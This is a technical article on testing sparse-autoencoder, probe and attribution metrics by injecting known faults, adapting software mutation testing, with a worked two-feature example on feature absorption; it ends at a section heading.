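# Injecting known faults to test whether interpretability metrics detect broken methods

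## Interpretability metrics and the idea of testing them with faults

Interpretability research tries to explain which properties of an input a neural network represents and which of them affect its output. Researchers judge the methods that produce these explanations with metrics, numbers that should be higher when a method describes the network better. Fault injection checks whether a metric behaves that way. A tester damages a copy of a working method in a known way and computes the metric on both versions. If the damaged copy scores as well as the original, the metric has failed to detect the fault. The procedure comes from software engineering, where researchers have studied it since the 1970s as mutation testing, a way to measure how good a set of tests is.

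Metrics need this kind of check because nobody can compare their results with the right answer. The target model, which is the network a method sets out to explain, is often a large language model, and its true features, the concepts in which it computes, are unknown. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes how researchers rely instead on proxies, substitute quantities that they can compute. Software testers call the lack of a right answer to check against the oracle problem. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) describes machine learning as a particularly bad case of this problem, since people build such systems to answer questions that have no earlier answer to compare with. Only a few of the 144 papers on testing machine learning in that survey dealt with interpretability.

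The harm from a bad proxy grows over time. Methods improve in small steps, as one version beats another by a slim margin and later work builds on the winner. Chanin argues that these steps add up to real progress if the metric tracks quality. Otherwise, researchers put effort into changes that only look like improvements and miss real ones. A metric that gives a broken method a good score is worst of all, because the error then affects everyone who uses the method to make a claim about a model.

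### Three methods and what they produce

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that appears in many of these studies, the vector has 2,304 entries. A single entry often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, with only a few features active at once.

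A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. Its input is an activation vector $x$ from the target model. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder first computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $z$ has one entry for each latent, the name for a unit of the autoencoder, and $f$ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, so that most entries of $z$ are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

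$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a sum of the directions of whichever latents fired, each multiplied by the strength of its latent, plus a constant. In the standard design, training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right]$$

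The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in the latents, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Newer designs enforce sparsity more directly. TopK, for instance, keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents.

The result is a dictionary of directions and, for any text, a short list of the latents that fire on it. The dictionaries are large. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 latents for every dimension of the activation, which gave 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B. The loss doesn't measure meaning, or what the target model does next with the activation. Researchers hope that good reconstruction from few latents will force the directions to match the model's real features, and the metrics have to show whether it did.

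A probe answers a narrower question. The researcher chooses a property, say whether a text is in French, collects texts with labels, runs them through the target model and records the activations. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from the activation, usually by logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so $p$ is the estimated probability that the property holds. The probe gives a prediction for each new text and a direction $w$ along which the property varies. If the predictions are accurate, the activations contain the information, though the model may never use it. Researchers also use probes to evaluate other methods. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a public suite of evaluations for sparse autoencoders, trains a probe to read the first letter of a word. It treats the probe's direction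 as the true one when scoring the autoencoder, so a flaw in the probe would also affect the autoencoder's score.

Attribution methods explain one output at a time by scoring how much each input token contributed to a number $F(x)$ that the target model computes from the input $x$, such as the probability of a particular answer. Occlusion removes token $i$, runs the model again and records the change, $a_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$. Integrated gradients starts from a neutral input, moves in small steps to the real one and adds up how sensitive the output is to each token along the way. Attention-based attribution takes its scores from the weights with which the model mixes information between tokens. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) compares all three with a random choice of tokens, which is a useful baseline because scores that do no better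 than random don't explain the output.

### The metrics

Reconstruction error is the average of $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, which makes it awkward to compare across layers or models, so researchers usually report explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}$$

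An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the autoencoder does no better than always guessing the average activation. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on an input. L1 is the sum of the latents' absolute values, $\sum_j |z_j|$, and it replaces L0 in the loss because a count of non-zero entries has no useful gradient. A low L0 alone does not make an autoencoder good, because one in which no latent ever fires has an L0 of zero and explains none of the variance. Comparisons of explained variance therefore make sense only at similar L0.

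These quantities describe how well the optimisation went. In its review of the field, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) likewise classes reconstruction error and sparsity as proxies that reflect optimisation behaviour and not semantic quality. Two further metrics are intended to measure meaning.

The automated interpretability score is computed with two calls to a language model. In the first call, the model receives texts that strongly activate a latent and returns a short description, such as "terms related to measurements". In the second, it receives the description and a set of unseen texts, and predicts which of them activate the latent. The score measures how well those predictions match the latent's actual activations. Korznikov and colleagues used 100 test texts for each latent, half of which activated it, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

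Sparse probing starts from a labelled concept. The researcher picks the $k$ latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples, trains a logistic regression on those latents alone, and reports its accuracy on new texts. High accuracy at $k = 1$ suggests that the autoencoder has a single latent for the concept.

Probe accuracy is the share of held-out examples that an ordinary probe, with access to the whole activation vector, classifies correctly. The faithfulness of an attribution is how closely its scores match each input feature's real effect on the output. A common way to measure faithfulness is to delete the highest-scoring features and see how far the output drops, on the reasoning that the drop should be steep if the attribution is faithful.

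Deletion can miss a feature that a model uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that a model may carry the same information along redundant pathways, in which case removing such a feature changes little. Interventions can also err in the other direction, by suggesting a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. The survey discusses a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit to the activations changes the model's answer through a route that was dormant before the edit.

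Some poor methods are known to have scored well on interpretability metrics. Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions, which gave them a ground truth, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. When some directions were much more frequent than others, as happens in real models, all four types reached an explained variance of about 0.71, even though TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them from the most frequent.

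The other case arose by accident in SAEBench. One of its metrics measures feature absorption, a defect in which a general latent ("starts with S") does not activate on certain words because a more specific latent ("short") already carries the same information. In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that the older ReLU design showed less absorption than newer ones. In March 2025, after they improved their training of ReLU autoencoders, the same design showed the most absorption. They now attribute the earlier result to a high share of dead latents, which never activate. If they are right, a defect in the autoencoders had improved their score, and the team discovered this only after changing the training code. Fault injection would create such a situation on purpose, before anyone relied on the metric.

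### Mutation testing in software

Consider a program of four lines that computes a bill:

```
def total(price, quantity, shipping):
    goods = price * quantity
    bill = goods + shipping
    return bill
```

A mutation tool copies the program and changes one operator, for example replacing the plus sign in the third line with a minus sign. Suppose the programmer's only test orders three items at 10 each with free shipping and checks that the total is 30. The original computes 30 + 0 and the mutant computes 30 − 0, so both pass and the mutant survives. A second test orders the same items with shipping of 5 and checks that the total is 35. The mutant returns 25 and fails, and testers say that the test has killed the mutant. The original program was correct throughout, but the first test could not detect whether shipping was added or subtracted.

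Now add three more mutants. One multiplies nowhere and adds price to quantity, one returns `goods` in place of `bill`, and one computes `shipping + goods`. The first test kills only the mutant that adds price to quantity, which returns 13. The second test kills that mutant too, along with the one that returns `goods`. No test can kill the mutant that computes `shipping + goods`, since it gives the same answer as the original on every input. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the count:

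$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

The first test scores 1/3 and the second 3/3. *Mutation 2000*, a review of the field by Offutt and Untch, says that this score measures the quality of the test cases, and that any testing of the software is a side effect. The tester looks at the surviving mutants, writes new tests to kill them and repeats the process until the score is high enough. Much of the manual work goes into identifying equivalent mutants, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs always agree.

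Richard Lipton proposed mutation testing in a 1971 term paper, but researchers usually cite DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), *Hints on Test Data Selection*, as its source. Real bugs are rarely a single wrong operator, so the method relies on two assumptions to justify testing with such simple faults. The competent programmer hypothesis, which Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) formalized in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, holds that a competent author's program is either correct or close to a correct one. The coupling effect, which DeMillo and colleagues proposed in the 1978 paper, holds that in many cases tests that uncover simple errors also uncover much more complex ones.

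The coupling effect is an empirical regularity, and it has exceptions. Budd and colleagues studied decision tables, very simple programs that look up an action from a list of yes-or-no conditions. They proved, under several assumptions, that inputs which kill every single-entry mutant of a table also distinguish it from every other table that behaves differently. One assumption is that each rule in the table leads to its own distinct set of actions, and the result fails without it. As a counterexample, they give two tables with four conditions each that treat one input differently, yet agree on eight test inputs that kill all the mutants of the first table. For ordinary programs, Offutt and Untch cite experimental support for the coupling effect from 1992 and theoretical support from 1995.

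They also report experiments on Mothra, a widely known mutation system from 1987 with 22 rules for generating mutants. Five of the rules gave almost the same coverage as all 22, with a quarter of the work or less. Where mutants take a lot of work, a small set of well-chosen faults may therefore give most of the benefit of a larger set, at least for programs.

### From programs to interpretability methods

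The parts carry over as follows.

| Software | Interpretability |
|---|---|
| Program | Method, together with the pipeline that runs it |
| Specification of the correct output | What the target model really computes, usually unknown |
| Test suite | Metrics |
| A test passes or fails | A score goes up or down |
| Mutant | Copy of the pipeline with one injected fault |
| Killed or survived | Detected or missed |
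| Equivalent mutant | Harmless change |
| Mutation score | Share of real faults that a metric detects |

Fault injection can work for interpretability methods despite the difference in the second row. A software tester must know that the original program gives the right output. Nobody knows that about an interpretability method, but fault injection requires only that the damaged copy be worse than the intact one. A tester can be confident of this ordering without knowing how good the intact method is in absolute terms.

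Harmless changes matter as much as faults in these tests, because a metric that reacts to every change would detect every fault and still be useless. For example, doubling all the encoder weights and biases of a ReLU autoencoder and halving its decoder directions doubles every latent's activation, but the same latents fire and the reconstruction is identical. Explained variance and L0 correctly stay the same, but L1 doubles, so anyone who treated a higher L1 as a sign of lower quality would wrongly conclude that the autoencoder had got worse.

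Two parts of the analogy are weaker. A program test passes or fails, whereas a metric gives a number that varies slightly between runs, so the tester needs a rule for how large a drop counts as detection. The competent programmer hypothesis, which assumes that faulty programs are close to correct ones, also has no obvious counterpart. An autoencoder that misses nine tenths of the true directions, as three of the four types did on the synthetic data, is more than one small error away from a correct one. Whether artificial faults resemble the failures of real methods has to be tested empirically.

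No published study appears to have tested interpretability metrics with the full procedure of planned faults, harmless changes as controls and a final mutation score. Chanin comes closest, with an audit that includes deliberately damaged autoencoders scored on six metrics. Much of the other relevant evidence comes from sanity checks, which compare a method with a randomised version of itself and tend to conflate two different tests.

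A researcher testing a method trusts the metric and checks whether the method beats a baseline. Testing the metric instead requires knowing that one version of the method is worse, then checking whether it scores lower. Both experiments compare the same two scores. If the scores are far apart, the method and the metric both pass. If they are close, the method may have learned little, it may have learned a good deal that the metric does not respond to, or the randomisation used to make the worse version may have done less harm than the researcher assumed.

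*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows how hard it is to tell whether a metric has missed a serious fault or the fault did little harm. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising current evaluation, not passing a verdict on autoencoders. In one of their comparisons, an autoencoder whose decoder directions had to stay near their random starting values scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. "Near" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which left a lot of freedom. A direction of length 1 could still have a learned component of length 0.6, in any direction perpendicular to the starting one in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and the encoder was free to learn as well. The constrained autoencoder may therefore have been only slightly worse than the trained one, in which case nearly equal scores would be correct. To use such a comparison to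 test the metric, the researcher has to establish the harm without relying on that metric.

### What changes when the program is a trained network

Mutation testing was applied to ordinary programs first, then to neural networks, and only later to interpretability metrics. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, used it to judge test data for image classifiers. Most of a classifier's logic lies in its trained weights, so changing an operator in the source code is of limited use and often just crashes the training program. They instead corrupted the training data by duplicating, mislabelling, deleting or reordering examples or by adding noise. They also altered the training program by adding or removing a layer or removing activation functions. Finally, they damaged trained networks directly, for instance by shuffling weights or silencing a neuron, which avoids retraining.

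They also had to replace the mutation score. Under the ordinary rule a single wrong answer kills a mutant, and with thousands of test images nearly every mutant gives at least one. They counted classes instead. A test set kills class $c$ of a mutant if it contains an image of that class that the original network classifies correctly and the mutant does not. With $M'$ for the set of mutants and $C$ for the set of classes, the score of a test set $T'$ is

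$$\frac{\sum_{m' \in M'} |\text{KilledClasses}(T', m')|}{|M'| \times |C|}$$

Under this score, a mutant that fails on one digit out of ten counts as a tenth of a kill. The study excluded mutants with error rates above 20% because such damage is too easy to detect. To check the score, the study compared test sets drawn evenly from all classes with test sets dominated by one class, and the even sets scored higher in every comparison. This is a small validation of the metric using a known fault, since an unbalanced test set is worse by design.

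Retraining makes it harder to tell whether a mutation caused a difference. An ordinary program gives the same output each time it runs, so any difference between original and mutant must come from the mutation. But two training runs of the same network on the same data usually give different weights and slightly different accuracy. The order of the examples can also matter, which is why DeepMutation includes reordering among its faults. *DEEPMETIS* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) therefore rejects a single drop in accuracy as evidence that a test set has killed a mutant. It uses a criterion from Jahangirova and Tonella, who retrained the original and the mutant 20 times each and compared the two groups statistically. A more recent variant, in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026), trains the clean and faulty models from the same random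 seeds and compares them in pairs.

The same division applies to interpretability pipelines. Introducing a fault into the training data of an autoencoder or a probe requires new training runs, whose results vary, whereas the weights of a trained autoencoder can be damaged without retraining, so that the intact and damaged copies differ only in the fault. Their scores can still differ by chance, because some metrics sample latents at random or depend on a language model's judgement, and may give the same autoencoder a slightly different score each time.

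## Choosing the faults and saying in advance what each metric should notice

Where a fault enters the pipeline affects how much work it takes to inject. It also limits which metrics can react, because each metric uses only some parts of the pipeline. L0, for example, depends only on the encoder and its input, so changing the decoder can't affect it. A tester therefore sorts the candidate faults by where they enter and, before running anything, writes down which scores each fault should lower.

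### Four places for a fault

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) similarly sorted a trained model's bugs into data contamination (such as wrong labels), model contamination (such as weights left at their initial values) and test-time contamination (such as inputs unlike the training data). These are all bugs in the model being explained. A test of interpretability metrics also has to damage the explanation method and its output.

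| Place | Examples of faults | What has to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Data and labels | Flip some of a probe's training labels; delete part of the training texts; make one class far more common; add noise to the activations | Training of the probe or autoencoder |
| Target model | Set half the weights to zero; swap two projections in an attention layer; shift the position indices; randomise all weights | The target model, and sometimes the method |
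| Method | Stop training early; force L0 too low; silence some latents; add noise to the encoder; exchange decoder directions | Training for the first two, nothing for the rest |
| Output | Exchange the descriptions of two latents; make a description too broad; shuffle attribution scores among tokens; reverse their order | Only the metric |

Tools for mutating neural networks supply many faults in data and labels. DeepMutation can mislabel data, delete it or add noise to it, and the same faults can be used on probes. *MUFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) describes another tool, DeepCrime, which can also unbalance the classes or make them overlap before training.

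The tester has to damage only the data the method learns from. Sparse probing also trains a classifier on labelled texts, but that classifier is part of the metric, so wrong labels there would make the metric faulty and leave the autoencoder intact. According to *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021), Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the training labels for a different purpose, to show that influence functions, which trace a prediction back to training examples, can help people find the flipped ones. They were testing an explanation method, and their metric was the number of flipped examples recovered.

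Damage to the target model needs the most care because it changes what the right explanation is. If a tester randomises a language model and trains a new autoencoder on it, the autoencoder may describe the random model accurately and so deserve a good score. It is safer to keep the method fixed and change only the model. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) did this in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*. They pruned models by setting 25%, 40% or 50% of the weights to zero, and kept using autoencoders that others had trained on the intact model.

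*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* provides 52 finer mutation operators for transformers. One sets the query projection, which helps determine what each token attends to, to zero, and another swaps it with the key projection. The study checks that each change took effect before comparing behaviour. Anyone testing metrics should do the same, because a mutation that never reached the computation looks just like a fault that the metric missed. The study describes a real bug of this kind, in which fine-tuning kept updating projection weights that the model no longer used. The loss fell and no error appeared, but the model's behaviour did not change.

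Faults can be introduced into a method during training or afterwards. Korznikov and colleagues introduced them during training, by holding an autoencoder's decoder or encoder at or near random values. After training, DeepMutation's operators can be applied almost unchanged, by silencing a latent instead of a neuron. Attribution methods can also be damaged through their settings, for example by changing the number of steps in integrated gradients.

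Output faults are the easiest to inject, because the method doesn't have to be run again. They are not always harmful. A large dictionary may contain latents with nearly the same meaning, and swapping their descriptions would make little difference. Shuffling attribution scores does no damage if the original scores were no better than random.

### Gross and graded faults

A gross fault destroys a component, for example by replacing every decoder direction with a random one. The tester can vary the severity of a graded fault, for example by changing the share of flipped labels. A metric that misses a gross fault has a serious defect, but one that detects it may still be too coarse to compare two reasonable methods. The transformer study runs its adjustable operators at low, medium and high settings for this reason, noting that almost any test exposes an extreme mutant.

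Kim and colleagues built a tool that uses binary search to find settings between such extreme mutants and equivalent ones. The tool adds an operator that only shrinks weights, so the damage grows smoothly.

Graded faults also allow a finer score than detected or missed. DeepCrime's score compares the range of settings that a test set exposes with the range that the training data exposes, on the assumption that mutants react most strongly to the data on which they were trained. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the training data exposes noise once it affects 30% of the examples and the test set only once it affects 50%, which gives

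$$\frac{1.0 - 0.5}{1.0 - 0.3} \approx 0.71$$

Interpretability has no obvious counterpart to the training data in this formula. A tester can still report the mildest fault setting that lowers each metric's score, and use it to compare metrics.

The setting is not the same thing as the harm. Pruning half the weights can disturb a model a little or a lot, depending on which half. If a layer computes $x = W x_{\text{in}}$ and pruning changes $W$ by $\Delta W$, Gupte and colleagues measure the disturbance by

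$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W\, x_{\text{in}} \rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Delta W\, \Sigma\, \Delta W^\top\right)$$

where $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x_{\text{in}} x_{\text{in}}^\top]$ describes how large the layer's inputs are in each direction. The simplest pruning method removes the smallest weights and ignores $\Sigma$, so it may delete a small weight that multiplies a very large input. It damaged the autoencoders' scores more than methods that take the inputs into account.

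The study also proves an upper limit on reconstruction error that grows with $\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes that a small change in the activation can cause only a proportionally small change in the reconstruction. That holds for ReLU but not for JumpReLU, which switches a latent on abruptly at a threshold. The public Gemma autoencoders use JumpReLU, so for them the limit is only a guide. $\varepsilon^2$ is still a better scale for grading this fault than the percentage of weights removed.

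For training faults, synthetic data can show how much harm each setting does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built activations from 50 known features, with 11 active on average, and trained autoencoders with L0 set to 5, 11 and 18. At 11 the autoencoder learned the true features. At 18 it still learned many of them, but at 5 every latent mixed several features. Setting L0 six too low therefore did much more damage than setting it seven too high, and a tester who graded the faults by distance from the correct L0 would expect the wrong response from a metric.

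### Why predictions come before the run

Swapping the decoder directions correctly leaves L0 unchanged, and this shouldn't count as a failure because L0 was designed only to count latents. For a similar reason, Chanin left SAEBench's absorption metric out of the audit, since it is meant to diagnose one specific defect rather than measure general quality.

When researchers use a metric to measure overall quality, every real fault it misses counts against it, even one it could not have detected. Someone who ranks autoencoders by their explained variance at a given L0, for example, is using those two numbers to summarize how good each autoencoder is.

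If the tester chooses the faults and decides what each metric should notice after seeing the scores, the test loses most of its value as evidence. The tester can excuse a favored metric's misses as outside its scope, or blame a disliked metric for missing faults it was never meant to detect. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for families of related concepts, such as fruit, which includes apple and banana, in autoencoders for a small language model. They registered in advance a measure that scored one latent at a time, and found that it mostly reflected the number of members in each family. They then developed a different measure on 50 families and fixed every choice before applying it to families they had not used before. Because the first measure was on record, readers know that the second was a replacement.

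For each fault and metric, the tester writes down whether the fault should worsen the score or need not affect it. Harmless changes get a stricter prediction, that no score should change. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) sets out two related requirements: a metric should stay stable under slight changes to its inputs and respond to disruptive ones.

The predictions below follow from how each metric works. For example, sparse probing uses the latents' activations and never the decoder.

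| Change | Should worsen | Need not react |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange decoder directions | Explained variance | L0, L1, sparse probing, automated interpretability score |
| Add strong noise to encoder weights | Explained variance, sparse probing, automated interpretability score | L0, L1 |
| Lower the thresholds at which latents fire | L0 | Explained variance, sparse probing |
| Exchange descriptions between unrelated latents | Automated interpretability score | Explained variance, L0, L1, sparse probing |
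| Flip many of a probe's training labels | Accuracy on new, correctly labelled texts | Accuracy on the training texts with their flipped labels |
| Shuffle attribution scores among tokens | Faithfulness measured by deletion | Any measure of how few tokens receive high scores |
| Multiply the encoder by 10 and divide the decoder by 10 (harmless) | None | All; any reaction is a false alarm |

The results of Chanin's experiment with a shuffled decoder on Gemma-2-2B agree with the first row for sparse probing and the automated interpretability score. The third row is less obvious. A latent that fires too often detects its concept less well, but Chanin points out that the classifier in sparse probing can learn its own threshold and ignore the weak extra activations.

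Such a table also shows which faults no metric is expected to detect, and these are gaps in the set of metrics. Gupte and colleagues matched metrics to failures in this way for pruned models. They assign poor reconstruction to explained variance and similar scores, broken latents to the absorption metric, and failed interventions to two metrics that remove chosen latents and check the effect on a probe. They warn that averages hide local damage, and that 5% of the latents can behave wrongly even when the reconstruction score is 0.99. They also argue that their four groups of metrics together cover every relevant way an autoencoder can fail. This argument assumes that the metrics measure what they were designed to measure, which fault injection has to test. Chanin's audit recommends against using either of the two intervention metrics.

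### A worked example with two features

An example small enough to calculate by hand shows how the predictions relate to the results. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors. The parent $p$ stands for a general feature, such as "starts with S", and the child $c$ for a specific feature that never occurs without the parent, such as the word "short". Of the inputs, 60% are empty ($x = 0$), 30% are $p$ and 10% are $p + c$.

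The correct autoencoder has one latent for each feature and no biases:

$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}(p \cdot x), \qquad z_2 = \text{ReLU}(c \cdot x), \qquad \hat{x} = z_1\, p + z_2\, c$$

It reconstructs every input perfectly, so its explained variance is 1. One latent fires on 30% of inputs and two fire on 10%, which gives an L0 of $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$. Every active latent has the value 1, so L1 is also 0.5.

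Computing explained variance also requires the variance of the inputs. The average input is $0.4p + 0.1c$, whose squared length is $0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17$. The average squared length of the inputs is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$. The variance is therefore $0.5 - 0.17 = 0.33$.

The fourth metric treats the parent latent as a detector for $p$. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's activations that occur on inputs containing $p$, recall $R$ is the share of inputs containing $p$ on which it fires, and F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$. The correct parent latent has an F1 of 1. Computing F1 requires knowing which inputs contain $p$, which is easy here but hard in a real model.

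The three faults are a swapped decoder, absorption and a dead child latent. Explained variance should drop with the swapped decoder and the dead latent, because both spoil the reconstruction. Parent F1 should drop only with absorption, because no other fault changes which inputs the parent latent fires on. L0 and L1 need not change with any of the faults.

**Swapped decoder.** This fault makes latent 1 write $c$ and latent 2 write $p$. On the input $p + c$, both latents fire and their sum is still correct. On the input $p$, the reconstruction is $c$, with a squared error of $\lVert p - c \rVert^2 = 2$. The average error is $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$, and the explained variance is $1 - 0.6/0.33 = -0.82$, which is worse than always guessing the average input. The fault doesn't change the encoder, so the other three scores stay the same.

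**Absorption.** The parent latent stops firing whenever the child is present, and the child latent writes both directions at once:

$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}((p - c) \cdot x), \qquad z_2 = \sqrt{2}\,\text{ReLU}(c \cdot x), \qquad \hat{x} = z_1\, p + z_2\, \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

On the input $p$, latent 1 has the value 1 and latent 2 is inactive. On $p + c$, latent 1 has the value $1 - 1 = 0$, while latent 2 has the value $\sqrt{2}$ and outputs exactly $p + c$. Reconstruction is therefore perfect. Only one latent now fires on any non-empty input, so L0 improves to 0.4 and L1 to $0.3 + 0.1\sqrt{2} = 0.441$. Of every 100 inputs, 40 contain $p$, and the parent latent fires on only 30 of them. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is $1.5/1.75 = 0.857$. Labelling this latent "starts with S" would therefore be wrong for a quarter of the inputs that contain $p$.

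**Dead child latent.** Latent 2 never fires, so $p + c$ is reconstructed as $p$, with a squared error of 1. The average squared error is 0.1, so the explained variance is $1 - 0.1/0.33 = 0.70$. L0 and L1 both improve to 0.4, and the parent latent works as before.

The harmless change, which multiplies the encoder by 10 and divides the decoder by 10, moves only L1, from 0.5 to 5.

| Version | Explained variance | L0 | L1 | Parent F1 |
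|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Swapped decoder | −0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Absorption | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.441 | 0.857 |
| Dead child latent | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| Harmless rescaling | 1.00 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| **Faults detected** | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Explained variance and parent F1 together detect all three faults. Each also behaved as predicted, so both would pass a test that checks only whether a metric does its own job. Their mutation scores of 2/3 and 1/3 matter to someone who wants to rely on a single metric. L1 detects no fault and raises a false alarm on the rescaling. With the opposite rescaling, L1 would fall to 0.05, which would look like a large improvement.

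The direction of a change also matters. L0 fell for two of the three faults. Ordinary mutation testing would count any difference from the original as a kill, but researchers read a lower L0 as better, so anyone choosing by L0 would have preferred the broken versions. A tester who knew that the correct L0 was 0.5 could treat any other value as a warning, but nobody knows the correct value for real language models.

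### When reconstruction and sparsity favour a faulty dictionary

The absorbed dictionary reconstructs as well as the correct one and is sparser on both measures. The standard training loss, which adds $\lambda$ times L1 to the squared error, is $0.5\lambda$ for the correct dictionary and $0.441\lambda$ for the absorbed one. The absorbed dictionary has the lower loss for every positive $\lambda$, so no choice of $\lambda$ removes the problem.

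Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved this for any parent and child of this kind. They introduced a number $\delta$ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption), gave the parent latent the encoder direction $p - \delta c$ and gave the child latent the decoder direction $c + \delta p$. Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features occur and $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent occurs alone, L1 is

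$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. With the numbers above it goes from 0.5 to 0.4. The worked example gives 0.441 because it keeps every decoder direction at length 1, a common rule that stops training from lowering L1 by rescaling alone.

The proof shows that absorption lowers the training loss, and training did produce it. In the same study, an autoencoder with four latents, trained on four perpendicular features, recovered all of them when they fired independently. When one feature could fire only alongside another, the autoencoder learned the absorbed solution for that pair and left the other two features intact. Absorption also appeared in every autoencoder the study tested on real language models.

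Zhang and colleagues use the word absorption mainly for a different fault, in which the dictionary keeps only the parent direction and loses the children altogether. In their model, each child direction is the parent plus a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$. When $k$ children are active, giving each its own latent costs $\lambda k$ under an L0 penalty and causes no error. A single parent latent costs only $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper once

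$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

For two children with $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. The formula compares only these two extremes, not dictionaries that mix them. Even so, autoencoders trained on synthetic data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The nearest equivalent in the worked example is the dead child latent. This fault does harm reconstruction, but under an L0 penalty its total loss is $0.1 + 0.4\lambda$, compared with $0.5\lambda$ for the correct dictionary, so its loss is lower once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.

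A faulty dictionary can also reconstruct better than a correct one. In the experiment with 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an autoencoder built from the true features only 5 active latents, fewer than the 11 needed for the data. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for a trained autoencoder with the same L0 whose latents all mixed several features. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training that starts there moves away from it. Researchers often compare designs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity, and at low L0 such a plot would lead them to reject a correct autoencoder.

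Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, also found that on larger synthetic data, autoencoders that choose their latents by matching pursuit improved their reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the true features. Matching pursuit is a more flexible procedure than a single encoder layer.

A set of metrics therefore needs at least one that checks the latents themselves. Parent F1 does this but requires labels. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes a measure that doesn't require labels, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. The rationale is that latents that mix the same features will point in similar directions. In the two-feature example, the average similarity is 0 for the correct dictionary and 0.71 under absorption. It stays at 0 for the other two faults and the harmless rescaling, so it could replace parent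 F1 here. In a real model, the true features may themselves overlap, so a value above 0 would not prove that anything is wrong.

Full absorption is also the easiest version to detect. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the parent feature vary slightly, the parent latent still fired when the child was present, but typically at 0.22 instead of the correct 1. An F1 that counts any activation as a hit would treat this latent as correct. The same happens in the worked example at $\delta = 0.5$. The parent latent fires at half strength on $p + c$, but explained variance and parent F1 both remain at 1, so the pair of metrics that detected every fault in the table misses this one. The cosine similarity of the decoder directions does change, rising to 0.45.

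## Deciding whether a metric has detected a fault

If a tester scores one unchanged autoencoder twice with different random seeds, the second score is lower about half the time. A lower score for a damaged copy is therefore not yet a detection. The decision takes six steps:

1. Confirm that the mutant is worse, using evidence other than the metric under test.
2. Move changes that do no harm into a separate control group.
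3. Measure how much the metric varies when nothing has changed.
4. Fix the direction in which the score should move and the size of change that counts.
5. Count the faults that the metric detects and the harmless changes to which it reacts.
6. Report how large each drop was, next to the verdict.

### Evidence that the mutant is worse

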